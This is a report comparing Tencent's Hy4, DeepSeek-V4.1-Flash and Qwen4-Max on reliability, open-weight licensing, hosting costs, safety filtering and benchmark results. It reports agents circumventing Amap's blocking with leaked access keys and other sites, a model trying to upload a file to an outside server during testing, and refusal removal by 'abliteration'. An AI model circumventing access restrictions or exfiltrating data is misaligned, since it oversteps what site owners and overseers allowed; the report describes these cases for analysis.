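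The number of tasks is also missing, but it can be narrowed down from the pass rate. If each task counted once, a model could score 96.15% by passing 25 of 26 tasks, and the total must be either a multiple of 26 or at least 441. With only 26 tasks, the result would be consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, while several hundred tasks would give a much more precise estimate.

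A DoNews reporter had a rougher experience the day after the launch, when they used WorkBuddy to ask Hy4 for an investment report on Tencent itself. Hy4 worked for nearly two hours, ran into several errors and used up the reporter's free quota, but it delivered the report, which was very optimistic about Tencent. The run was a success by the first meaning of reliability, though anyone relying on the report would still need to check its facts.

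Some of the trouble that day may have come from usage limits rather than the model. TechNode's *Tencent expands Hy4 inference capacity tenfold as WorkBuddy demand surges* (2026) reported that many WorkBuddy users had reached their limits because of heavy demand, and that Tencent had increased its capacity for running Hy4 tenfold by 5 November. Long jobs are especially vulnerable because they can run out of quota halfway through.

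DeepSeek's launch announcement for V4.1-Flash links to the company's DeepSeek Harness product but gives no details about it. The announcement also lists OpenCode and Tencent's WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy as official partners. Alibaba, like Tencent, has separate products for coding and office work, Qoder and QwenWork, and offered Qwen4-Max Preview in both from the start. ifeng's report on that release gives no pass rates or error rates for either product.

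Tencent also supports DeepSeek's model in WorkBuddy, so any check it builds there can catch DeepSeek's mistakes as well as Hy4's. This makes the two companies' approaches to reliability less clearly rivals. In the table above, catching 90% of errors raises the weaker model's success rate from 37% to 90%, but the stronger one's only from 90% to 99%. A good harness can therefore narrow the gap between models, and Tencent's work on WorkBuddy may give customers less reason to choose Hy4. However, Hy4 should benefit more from tools it has trained with. Tencent has also made Hy4 available in OpenCode, which could serve as the neutral harness for testing this.

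### Persistence at a blocked website

An agent that recovers well from errors keeps trying other methods when one fails. This helps when a scan won't open, but it can cause trouble when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. In October, Tencent disclosed that agents it was using to evaluate other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes this as apparently the first such admission by a major Chinese company.

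The research group Swarmchasers noticed the agents making 2,818 attempts to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, between 28 September and 8 October. The agents were looking for ordinary facts, such as which entrances people use at parks and zoos. When Amap blocked their automated requests, they went through other websites and used access keys they had found in public code. Most attempts failed, but some returned information from stored copies of pages. The researchers also put hidden text on their own web pages, and some agents responded by asking them for help, according to Beijing News' *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？腾讯回应* (2026).

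Tencent said in a post on X that the activity did not come from its Hunyuan models, the family that includes Hy4, and that it had found no sign of deliberate targeting or coordination. It said it was strengthening its network access controls and its monitoring of agents. Both measures work outside the model, so a network control can stop any agent from reaching a forbidden site, however persistently the agent tries.

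## Open and closed weights

Tencent could restrict those agents because it was running them itself. If the company in the invoice example uses a model through the maker's service, it can choose the harness, but the maker decides which version of the model runs, how long that version stays available and what happens to the invoices on the maker's servers. With open weights, the company can make those decisions itself if it has the hardware.

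### What each company released

DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash on launch day under the MIT licence, which it had also used for V4-Flash-0731, its small model from the summer. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice.

Tencent released the weights of Hy4 preview just as quickly in August. According to IntuitionLabs' *Tencent Hy4 Preview* (2026), it chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives similar freedoms and adds rights to the contributors' relevant patents. The finished model's weights took longer. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) called Hy4 an open-source model on 4 November, but Tencent, which had promised the weights in the "coming days", released them 16 days later, on 20 November, again under Apache 2.0. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*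 (2026) confirms that the finished model has 49 billion active parameters, like the preview. It also lists video as an input, which Tencent's launch announcement did not mention.

Tencent released the smaller Hy4 flash under a different licence, its own Tencent Hy License, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026). A company's own licence can set limits that MIT and Apache 2.0 do not, such as where or at what scale a business may use the model, so customers need to read it before they build on flash.

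Stan reported that Alibaba, by contrast, is keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, although it opened those of earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba has promised smaller open models in the Qwen4 family, but anyone who wants to host one of its flagships has to use the older Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights it published.

| Model | Launch (2026) | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | at launch | Apache 2.0 |
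| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 September | at launch | MIT |
| Hy4 | 4 November | 20 November | Apache 2.0 |
| Hy4 flash | 16 November | 18 November | Tencent Hy License |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | no | – |

### Running the invoice job in-house

The invoice job sends the invoices to a provider if the model runs on that provider's servers, but a company that hosts the model itself can keep them on its own network. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open models, puts openness and performance near the top of the factors developers weigh when choosing a model.

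A privately hosted agent can still send data outside, however, because the model writes tool calls and the harness carries them out. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere sells competing models, and a single incident doesn't establish whether the cause was the model's training or something in the test. Either way, a company running the model in-house would still need to block the connection to protect such a file.

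Having the weights also lets users train a model further. The company could record its staff looking up prices in the old accounting program and train a model on the recordings. Tencent has made this easier by publishing fine-tuning resources for Hy4 and a base version of Hy4 flash.

The memory needed to retrain a model depends on the method. Standard training updates every parameter and takes about 16 bytes for each, because the computer also has to store the direction of the next adjustment and running averages of past ones. Hy4 flash would need 3.6 TB, or 45 processors with 80 GB each. Low-rank adaptation, a common shortcut, needs far less memory because it freezes the original parameters and trains small additional matrices. A company can use either method on Hy4 flash without asking Tencent, but only Alibaba can retrain Qwen4-Max.

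### Keeping the same version

People who set up an agent adapt its instructions, tools and checks to how one model behaves. If an office worker has tested a model on ten prices from the accounting program, the result holds only while the model stays the same. With fixed weights, the chances of success on a given job don't change suddenly, though individual runs still vary because the model picks tokens partly at random.

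DeepSeek's customers had four days to prepare when the company rerouted V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash in September, and some users objected. Many probably benefited, because V4.1-Flash was cheaper and scored higher in DeepSeek's own tests of the finished models. But V4-Pro's base model had been better at handling long documents and recalling facts, so an agent that read long contracts could well have become worse. DeepSeek had published V4-Pro's weights, so dissatisfied customers could run the old model themselves or look for another host.

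Users of Qwen4-Max Preview had no such option. Alibaba had planned to keep the preview open to Token Plan subscribers until 25 November (Seyfferth, 2026, *Alibaba öffnet Qwen4-Max als zweiwöchige Vorschau*). It then retired the preview, but it still accepts requests under the old model name and bills them at the finished model's rate (Kowalski, 2026, *Alibaba retires Qwen4-Max-Preview and switches the old ID to standard pricing*). Software that uses the old name keeps working, perhaps at a different price. Alibaba had always described the preview as temporary, but if the preview did one company's job better than the finished model, that company can't get it back.

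A third-party host can also withdraw an open model. The hosting company Doubleword retired the original V4-Flash on 30 October and recommended the 0731 version instead. Its customers had to switch models or use the original elsewhere.

Staying on an old version also has a disadvantage. In September, Tencent updated Hy4 preview to reduce its excessive checking. A company that had downloaded the August files would have kept paying for the extra checks until it replaced those files.

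### The memory each model needs

Each token may need different experts, so a fast server keeps all of a model's parameters in memory. The memory for the parameters alone is

M = P × b/8

where P is the number of parameters in billions, b is the number of bits used to store each one, and M is in gigabytes. The published files can be larger than what an operator ends up using. Willison noted that those of Hy4 preview take up 1.56 TB, which is about 16 bits per parameter. Operators can convert the parameters to 8 bits, usually with little loss of quality, or to 4 bits with a greater risk of it. Tencent also offers ready-made 8-bit versions of Hy4 preview and Hy4 flash.

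| Model | Total parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB processors needed (8 bits / 4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 770 billion | 770 GB | 385 GB | 10 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without Engram tables | 552 billion | 552 GB | 276 GB | 7 / 4 |
| Hy4 flash | 224 billion | 224 GB | 112 GB | 3 / 2 |

V4.1-Flash also needs about 196 GB of ordinary memory for its Engram tables. The processor counts are minimums that leave little or no room for the KV cache. Operators often round up to two, four or eight processors, which makes the network easier to divide evenly. A server with eight 80 GB processors has 640 GB, so it can run Hy4 at 4 bits but not at 8. DeepSeek's sample command for V4-Flash-0731 splits the model over four processors. At 4 bits, V4-Flash's 284 billion parameters (Doubleword's figure) would fit on two, but using four leaves room for many users' caches.

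Home computers fall well short of this. A graphics card with 32 GB could hold 64 billion parameters at 4 bits and nothing else. Hy4 flash would fit on a desktop computer whose graphics processor can use 128 GB of memory, but it would run slowly. For each token, the processor has to fetch 12 billion active parameters, or 6 GB at 4 bits. If the memory delivers 250 GB a second, the model can write at most 42 tokens a second. The 25,000 output tokens of the invoice job would take at least ten minutes, compared with less than three at the speed Tencent reports for its own service.

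A business could rent the processors, but it would need to run a great many jobs to justify the expense. Suppose each processor costs $2 an hour. Four of them, enough for V4.1-Flash at 4 bits, would cost $5,760 for a 30-day month. DeepSeek charges about 3.6 cents for the invoice job off-peak, so the business would have to run 160,000 such jobs a month to break even, and few companies have that many invoices. At that volume, the four processors would have to generate more than 1,500 tokens a second, day and night.

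A company that hosts V4.1-Flash itself is usually paying extra for privacy or control. Most other customers benefit from open weights indirectly, because several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price and terms.

### Safeguards after release

People who want to misuse a model have the same freedom. Reuters reported that Tencent responded by filtering Hy4's training data to remove material on exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a security flaw), reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission to find its weaknesses). The remaining security data was meant to be defensive.

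Tencent said that Hy4's biology capabilities were well below high-risk thresholds and promised to release a system card with the weights, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026). TechNode reported that Tencent published a safety evaluation card for Hy4, but did not mention the card's results. "Well below" means little unless readers know where Tencent set the thresholds, who did the testing, and whether the testers examined only the released model or also tried retraining it for harmful purposes.

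Outsiders can do such retraining with any open model. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open weights by the European think tank CFG, argues that developers cannot contain a model once they have released it, and that others can fine-tune it to get around its safeguards. Some protections are lost even without fine-tuning. If a provider screens requests on its own servers, that screening doesn't apply when someone else hosts the model.

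Training an open model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), a Swedish summary of international reporting, describes refusals in open models as easy to remove through "abliteration". This technique finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. Users can then get whatever information the model has on the forbidden subject.

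Tencent's filtering is more robust because a model can't output knowledge it never learned, but someone may be able to add that knowledge later. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson examined models trained on DNA and protein sequences whose developers had left out data on dangerous viruses. In some cases, fine-tuning quickly restored the missing knowledge. The models also showed signs of having retained some relevant knowledge despite the filtering.

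Those models work with genetic sequences, so the results don't show how quickly someone could turn Hy4 into a hacking tool. Two other features of Hy4 weaken the filter. It is built to use tools, including web search, which can bring the missing material into its context window without retraining. It is also good at programming, and finding bugs to fix takes much the same skill as finding bugs to exploit. The filter probably makes Hy4 less useful to an attacker with little knowledge, but it may only delay someone with the skill and money to retrain the model.

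Filtering can also hurt defenders, who use reverse engineering to understand malicious software and penetration testing to find holes before criminals do. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that after an attack on Hugging Face, closed American models such as Claude refused to analyse the attackers' commands because of their safety filters. Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to interpret the logs. Yao offered this as a case for open models, but it is also a reason to check whether Hy4, which has gaps in offensive security, could still interpret such logs.

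Alibaba described similar filtering for Qwen4-Max, even though it kept the weights closed. According to Stan, the company kept data on finding and fixing software flaws, removed data meant to strengthen attack skills, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Because only Alibaba runs the model, it can also screen requests, block abusive accounts and repair a safeguard that someone has bypassed. Tencent can do these things for customers of its own service but not for people who run their own copy of Hy4.

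These advantages depend on how well the provider uses them. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards failed almost completely against attempts to bypass them, and that anyone with access to the API could exploit the weakness. It did not test V4.1-Flash, which came out four months later.

### Why open or close a model

Tencent has explained its position in the most detail. It told Reuters it was committed to "a more responsible approach to model training, open-sourcing, and release". Techkoll reports that Yao argues for a mix of open and closed models because more people can then use the technology for defence. Yao considers biology harder than cybersecurity because the knowledge needed for attack and defence is harder to separate, and has urged the whole industry to proceed carefully. This would explain why Tencent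 opened Hy4 only after filtering its training data. It might also explain the 16-day wait, but Tencent could equally have wanted to offer the model on its own cloud service first.

Tencent also has commercial reasons not to worry about giving Hy4 away, since it can earn money from WorkBuddy, its cloud service and its other apps even if others host the model. DeepSeek has fewer products to earn money from, but it has built its reputation on open models, and other hosts would find it hard to undercut its low price for cached input. Both explanations are inferences from how the companies do business.

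Alibaba's likeliest motive for keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max closed seems to be protecting its cloud business from competitors who would sell the same model at a lower price. The organisations that could have run it are mostly large companies and rival cloud providers. Ordinary users lost little, because at 4 bits the model's 2.4 trillion parameters would fill 1.2 TB, or 15 processors with 80 GB each, even without its lookup table. Safety alone does not explain the decision well, since Tencent applied similar filtering and then published its model. The suspicion that followed Cohere's report may also have made an open release less attractive.

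### Pressure from governments

The Chinese government has not settled how open its companies should be. In July, Popa (2026) reported in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that the government was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models. Tang Jie, founder of the company behind GLM-5.2, argued against such barriers and said openness makes AI more secure. Five days later, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in a speech in Shanghai. Many observers took that as a decision in favour of open models, but Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's next point was about security and control. Chinese regulation of generative AI also gives equal emphasis to development and security, so officials could tighten the rules without reversing any stated policy.

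In October, they proposed a way to do so. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through apps or APIs, and it exempts technology that companies have already made public. On 20 November, the day Tencent published Hy4's weights, the Republican chairs of two US House committees issued a report that called the spread of Chinese open models among American companies a security risk. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

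These proposals would affect the three models differently. The Chinese exemption should cover the published weights of V4.1-Flash and Hy4, and foreign customers could still use Qwen4-Max through its API. A future V4.1-Pro or Hy5 would not be exempt before its release, although the draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The House proposal is aimed at open models, so an American contractor could have to stop using V4.1-Flash and Hy4 for federal work, even on its own servers. As described, it does not cover Qwen4-Max, whose weights are closed. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests why American companies might want open Chinese models: the United States has relied on having the most advanced models, and that strategy may be losing ground to cheaper, open ones.

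## What the comparative tests show

Published tests measure the quality of the three models' work in different ways. Some rely on professionals' judgement, others on ordinary users' reactions or on a program that checks the answers. Testers also used different versions of the models and allowed them different amounts of reasoning, and many of the gaps they found between the models are small.

### Tencent's blind test in finance

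Tencent's Hy4 team and Tencent Financial Technology ran a finance test. The judges were 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, who did not know which model had produced which answer. Tencent published average scores over 579 tasks based on real financial work. Hy4 came first with 3.04, just ahead of V4.1-Flash-1017 with 2.97, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both got 2.68.

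The announcement does not give the scoring scale. If it runs from 1 to 5, all four models scored near the middle, but if the maximum is 4, Hy4 did rather well. The announcement also omits how many judges scored each task and how much their scores varied, so the 0.07 gap between the top two models is hard to interpret.

A rough calculation helps. If each task gives one score per model, the 95% margin of error on the average gap is about

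1.96 × s/√n

Here n is the number of tasks, 579, and s is the standard deviation of the gap, which measures how much the gap varies from task to task. If s is one point, which would not be unusual on a five-point scale, the margin is 0.08 and Hy4's lead of 0.07 could be due to chance. The lead would exceed the margin only if s were below 0.86. Hy4 would also lose its lead if the judges had given it one point less on 41 of the 579 tasks. Its lead of 0.36 over Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 is more than four times the margin, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

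Blinding stops judges from favouring a model they like, but a company can still choose tasks that suit its own model. Tencent had trained Hy4 on tens of thousands of finance tasks, and the test tasks may well have resembled them. DeepSeek's result is therefore more impressive, because V4.1-Flash performed about as well as Hy4 in a field that Tencent had specially prepared for.

An outside test in a related profession, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* test for tax work, was much harder. Agents have to search a client's records for problems the client may have missed, and an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. Hy4 preview passed 1.6% of attempts and V4.1-Flash-1017 passed 1.2%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8%, so none of these models could yet do the work unsupervised. The scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 attempts per model. If so, Hy4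 preview passed eight attempts and V4.1-Flash six, which is no real difference.

### How Agent Arena ranks models

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by how they do with the people who use them. In its Agent Mode, a user hands over a whole job, such as building a website or researching a market, and the site picks a model at random to carry it out. The user never learns which model it was. Arena originally recorded five signals from these sessions:

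- Confirmed success is whether the user's last click on a task was an approval or a disapproval.
- Praise versus complaint compares the user's positive and negative messages.
- Steerability is whether the model's fix satisfies a user who has corrected it.
- Bash recovery counts how many commands the model needs to get back on track after one fails through its own fault.
- Tool hallucination records whether the model calls a tool that doesn't exist.

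For each signal, Arena compares the model's average result with that of all the models in the ranking. If K models take part and Ȳ is a model's average result, the effect of model m is

Δₘ = Ȳₘ − (Ȳ₁ + Ȳ₂ + … + Ȳ_K)/K

The headline score, called net improvement, is the average of these effects over the signals. Arena gives recent sessions more weight. It assigns models at random, so apart from chance, a difference between two models' scores reflects the models themselves and not harder jobs or bad-tempered users.

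A net improvement of 5% means a model did somewhat better than the average model on a mix of different measures. It isn't a success rate, and it depends on which other models are in the ranking.

### The three models on Agent Arena

Arena added V4.1-Flash-1017 on 19 October, two days after its release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026) reported the first result a day later. The model ranked 11th overall and first among open models, with a net improvement of 5.13% and a median cost of about $0.18 per task over 7,498 sessions.

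DoNews reported a tool hallucination rate of 0.48% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Arena calculates each signal as a difference from the average model, so the figure may mean that V4.1-Flash was 0.48 percentage points better than average. If it is a rate, the model invented a tool in about one task out of 208. IT之家, which reported the rankings for 16 to 22 November, similarly gives Qwen4-Max a confirmed success rate of 8.87%, which is implausibly low for a top-20 model if it really is a rate. IT之家 lists the same 0.48% for Hy4, so neither Hy4 nor V4.1-Flash has a visible advantage in avoiding invented tools.

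Hy4 overtook DeepSeek's model in early November. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一，实验室排名全球第五但单模型列第13* (2026) reported a net improvement of 5.4% for Hy4 across more than 12,000 sessions, at a median cost of $0.57 per task. The figure for Hy4 preview was 1.1%. The finished model ranked 13th overall on Arena, although Tencent ranked fifth among companies.

By the week of 16 to 22 November, Qwen4-Max had entered the ranking in 18th place with 7.3%, and Hy4 was 21st with 6.09%. Hy4's score had risen since early November, but it had dropped eight places. New models and a change of method each explain part of this. On 18 November, Arena stopped counting tool hallucination, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). The index now averages four equally weighted signals (Arena, 2026).

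When Hy4's overall score was 4.7%, its reported results on the other four signals were 8.7%, 3.8%, 5.7% and 6.2%, an average of 6.1%. Dropping the fifth signal could therefore have added more than a percentage point without any change in the model. For this reason, DeepSeek's 5.13% from October can't be compared with Qwen4-Max's 7.3% from November.

The gaps between the three are also small compared with the uncertainty. With 7,498 sessions, a yes-or-no signal recorded in every session has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, and signals that appear in only some sessions, such as corrections, have a wider margin. The 0.27-point gap between V4.1-Flash's October score and Hy4's score in early November is well within these margins. Qwen4-Max had only just joined, so its 1.2-point lead over Hy4 could also be chance. IT之家 gives a margin of 3 points for Claude Fable 5.2, the leader at 27.44%.

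How well these results carry over to the invoice job depends on how similar Arena's sessions are to it. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 9.1% were creating documents. Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, a third of the invoice job's 50 steps, and a quarter used no tools. Most users also can't check everything. If a chart leaves out a supplier and the user clicks approve, Arena records a success. It has since started a separate index that tracks, among other things, how often a model claims to have finished when it hasn't.

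### Code written in sessions and code judged by eye

One of Arena's newer indexes covers only coding sessions. On its chart of the best models for their cost, Arena lists these scores:

| Model | Coding score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | $8.60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Medium) | 1,232 | $0.80 |
| Hy4 | 1,203 | $0.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (Medium) | 1,190 | $0.22 |
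| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 (Max) | 1,127 | $0.20 |

The words in brackets are reasoning settings. Hy4 scores 76 points higher than V4.1-Flash but costs almost three times as much. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scores 13 points below Hy4 at 40% of the cost, and 63 points above V4.1-Flash for two cents more. DeepSeek's very low token prices therefore give it a much smaller cost advantage per task here than the prices alone suggest.

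Qwen4-Max isn't on this chart, perhaps because another model does better for the same money, or because Arena had not yet recorded the cost of enough sessions, as was the case for ten models.

Code Arena's WebDev ranking works differently. Users see two anonymous results for the same web design request and vote for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is d points ahead should win a share of votes equal to

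P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

IT之家 gives these scores for 16 to 22 November:

| Model | Place | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xHigh) | 1 | 1,824 ± 16 | 2,042 |
| Qwen4-Max (xHigh) | 9 | 1,751 ± 16 | 1,797 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) | 17 | 1,683 ± 9 | 6,022 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 (Max) | 23 | 1,658 ± 6 | 18,037 |
| Hy4 | 26 | 1,650 ± 12 | 2,909 |

Qwen4-Max has a clear lead of 93 points over V4.1-Flash, so users should prefer its pages about 63% of the time. V4.1-Flash and Hy4 are tied, because the eight-point gap between them is smaller than the margins of error.

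A model can fall in this ranking without losing points. 一水 reported Qwen4-Max in sixth place with 1,750 points the day after its launch. Five days later it had 1,751 points but was ninth, because three new models from OpenAI and Google had entered above it.

Hy4's lead over V4.1-Flash on coding sessions can be consistent with their tie on web pages. WebDev voters compare finished pages, while the session index also reflects how a model responds to corrections and recovers from failed commands, which users notice over a long job. The session index is therefore more relevant to someone who wants an agent to maintain software.

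### The Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has changed since August, when V4-Pro scored 53 on it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for a quarter. Tests in which the model uses tools or a command line make up about 60% of the weight, and question answering makes up most of the rest.

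Two of the tests resemble the invoice job. AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15%, has 91 office tasks with thousands of source files, and a model may take up to 500 turns on each task. All models use the same harness, Stirrup. Panels of three AI models judge the work, to reduce bias towards models from a judge's own family. AutomationBench-AA, which counts for 5%, has 657 tasks in simulated business software. A model that breaks a rule gets no credit for that task, however much of the work it finished.

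The following scores appear to use version 5 of the index:

| Model | Index score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| Qwen4-Max | 43 |
| Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 34 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 29 |
| Hy4 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | – |

A dash means the cited sources don't give a score on this version. The second and third rows come from TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and the fourth from Artificial Analysis (2026). The 34 for Qwen3.8-Max follows from 一水's report that Qwen4-Max scored nine points higher.

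*Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* (Blake, 2026) reports the top score but doesn't say which version of the index it comes from. The older Claude Opus 5 already had 63 in August, so a score of 58 could take the lead only on the newer, harder version. The article appeared before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra entered Arena's rankings, and either may have a higher score.

A reader who compared V4-Pro's 53 from August with Qwen4-Max's 43 from November, which are on different scales, would wrongly conclude that Alibaba's newest model was ten points worse than one DeepSeek had already replaced. Subtracting a fixed number from the older scores doesn't solve the problem, because different models' scores fell by different amounts. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* gave Qwen3.8-Max 56 points and Qwen3.7 Max 46 on the older scale.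 Artificial Analysis now has Qwen3.7 Max at 29, a drop of 17 points, while Qwen3.8-Max dropped 22, which halved the gap between them.

Small gaps on the current index also deserve some caution. Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks but counts for 15% of the total, so solving seven more would raise a model's score by 1.5 points, half the gap between Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### DeepSWE and Alibaba's own table

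Artificial Analysis also rates coding agents separately, partly on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long software-engineering tasks. According to its *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, an agent gets three attempts at each task, and a program decides whether the changed code passes. A judge's taste therefore doesn't influence the score, but the harness still does, because the test rates a complete agent.

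With 113 jobs, DeepSWE can distinguish only models that are fairly far apart in ability. For an agent that passes about half the time, the margin of error is 5 points if its three attempts at each job are independent, and 9 points if it always passes or always fails a given job. Jobs that are far too easy or too hard are closer to the second case. A lead of two or three points in a launch announcement is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

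Qwen4-Max comes first on four of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's launch table. If five equally good models were compared on 16 benchmarks, each would come first on about three, so the result is consistent with a model that is competitive with the others in the table but not dominant. The results also depend on which benchmarks and rival models Alibaba chose and on the settings it used for them.

EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) relays Alibaba's claim that the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding. Code Arena's rankings support this, at least for web pages. Qwen4-Max stood just above Fable 5.1 the day after launch, and it later led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 68 points. By then, Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 was also in the ranking, 73 points ahead of Qwen4-Max.

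### The results side by side

| Test | Model version | Reasoning effort | Harness | Date (2026) | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, blind | Hy4 | – | – | 4 November | Tencent | 3.04 |
| Finance, blind | V4.1-Flash-1017 | – | – | 4 November | Tencent | 2.97 |
| DAYJOB, tax | Hy4 preview | – | – | – | Surge AI | 1.6% |
| DAYJOB, tax | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Max | – | – | Surge AI | 1.2% |
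| Agent Arena, five signals | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Max | Arena's | 20 October | Arena | +5.13% |
| Agent Arena, five signals | Hy4 | – | Arena's | 6 November | Arena | +5.4% |
| Agent Arena | Hy4 | – | Arena's | 16–22 November | Arena | +6.09% |
| Agent Arena | Qwen4-Max | xHigh | Arena's | 16–22 November | Arena | +7.3% |
| Arena coding sessions | Hy4 | – | Arena's | after 18 November | Arena | 1,203 |
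| Arena coding sessions | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Max | Arena's | after 18 November | Arena | 1,127 |
| Code Arena WebDev | Qwen4-Max | xHigh | Arena's | 16–22 November | Arena | 1,751 |
| Code Arena WebDev | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Max | Arena's | 16–22 November | Arena | 1,658 |
| Code Arena WebDev | Hy4 | – | Arena's | 16–22 November | Arena | 1,650 |
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | Qwen4-Max | – | Stirrup for AA-Briefcase | 16 November | Artificial Analysis | 43 |
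| DeepSWE v1.1 | – | – | – | – | Artificial Analysis | – |

Dates refer to publication or to the week a ranking covers. Scores are comparable only within the same test and period, and even then the models may have run at different settings. "Max" and "xHigh" are each company's own labels and don't correspond to fixed numbers of tokens.

A model can often score higher by working longer. According to The Decoder, Qwen3.8-Max scored 468 Elo points higher than Qwen3.7 Max on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, but took 64 steps per task instead of 14. If a ranking leaves out cost, a model that works longer can place higher even when the customer would prefer the cheaper result.

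Hy4 and V4.1-Flash were nearly level in finance, on web pages and in Agent Arena's overall score. Hy4 had a clear lead only in coding sessions. On Agent Arena, V4.1-Flash cost about a third as much per task as Hy4. Franzen had already reported in September that early outside evidence pointed to good value for money rather than a clear lead in ability.

Qwen4-Max did best of the three on web pages and probably in agent sessions, but it came out too late for Tencent's finance test, so no office-work result covers all three models. This matters to anyone choosing a model for the invoice job, because how well a model designs web pages is a poor guide to how well it reads invoices.

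The test results conflict most clearly on Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored three points higher than Qwen4-Max on the Artificial Analysis index but had only 3.92% on Agent Arena, against 7.3% for Qwen4-Max. A large part of the index tests factual knowledge and difficult science, which Arena's users may seldom need. Kimi also did worse than Hy4 in finance and on Agent Arena but better on web pages, so the ranking of these models depends on the task.

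The leading closed models came out ahead in every test that included them, often by a wide margin, and they weren't always much more expensive. In an earlier Arena chart, *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, GPT-6.1 Sol had a net improvement of 13.72% at $0.75 per task. In early November, Hy4 had an improvement of 5.4% at $0.57. A customer who didn't need open weights could get a much larger improvement for 18 cents more per task, though V4.1-Flash, at $0.19, cost about a quarter as much as Sol.
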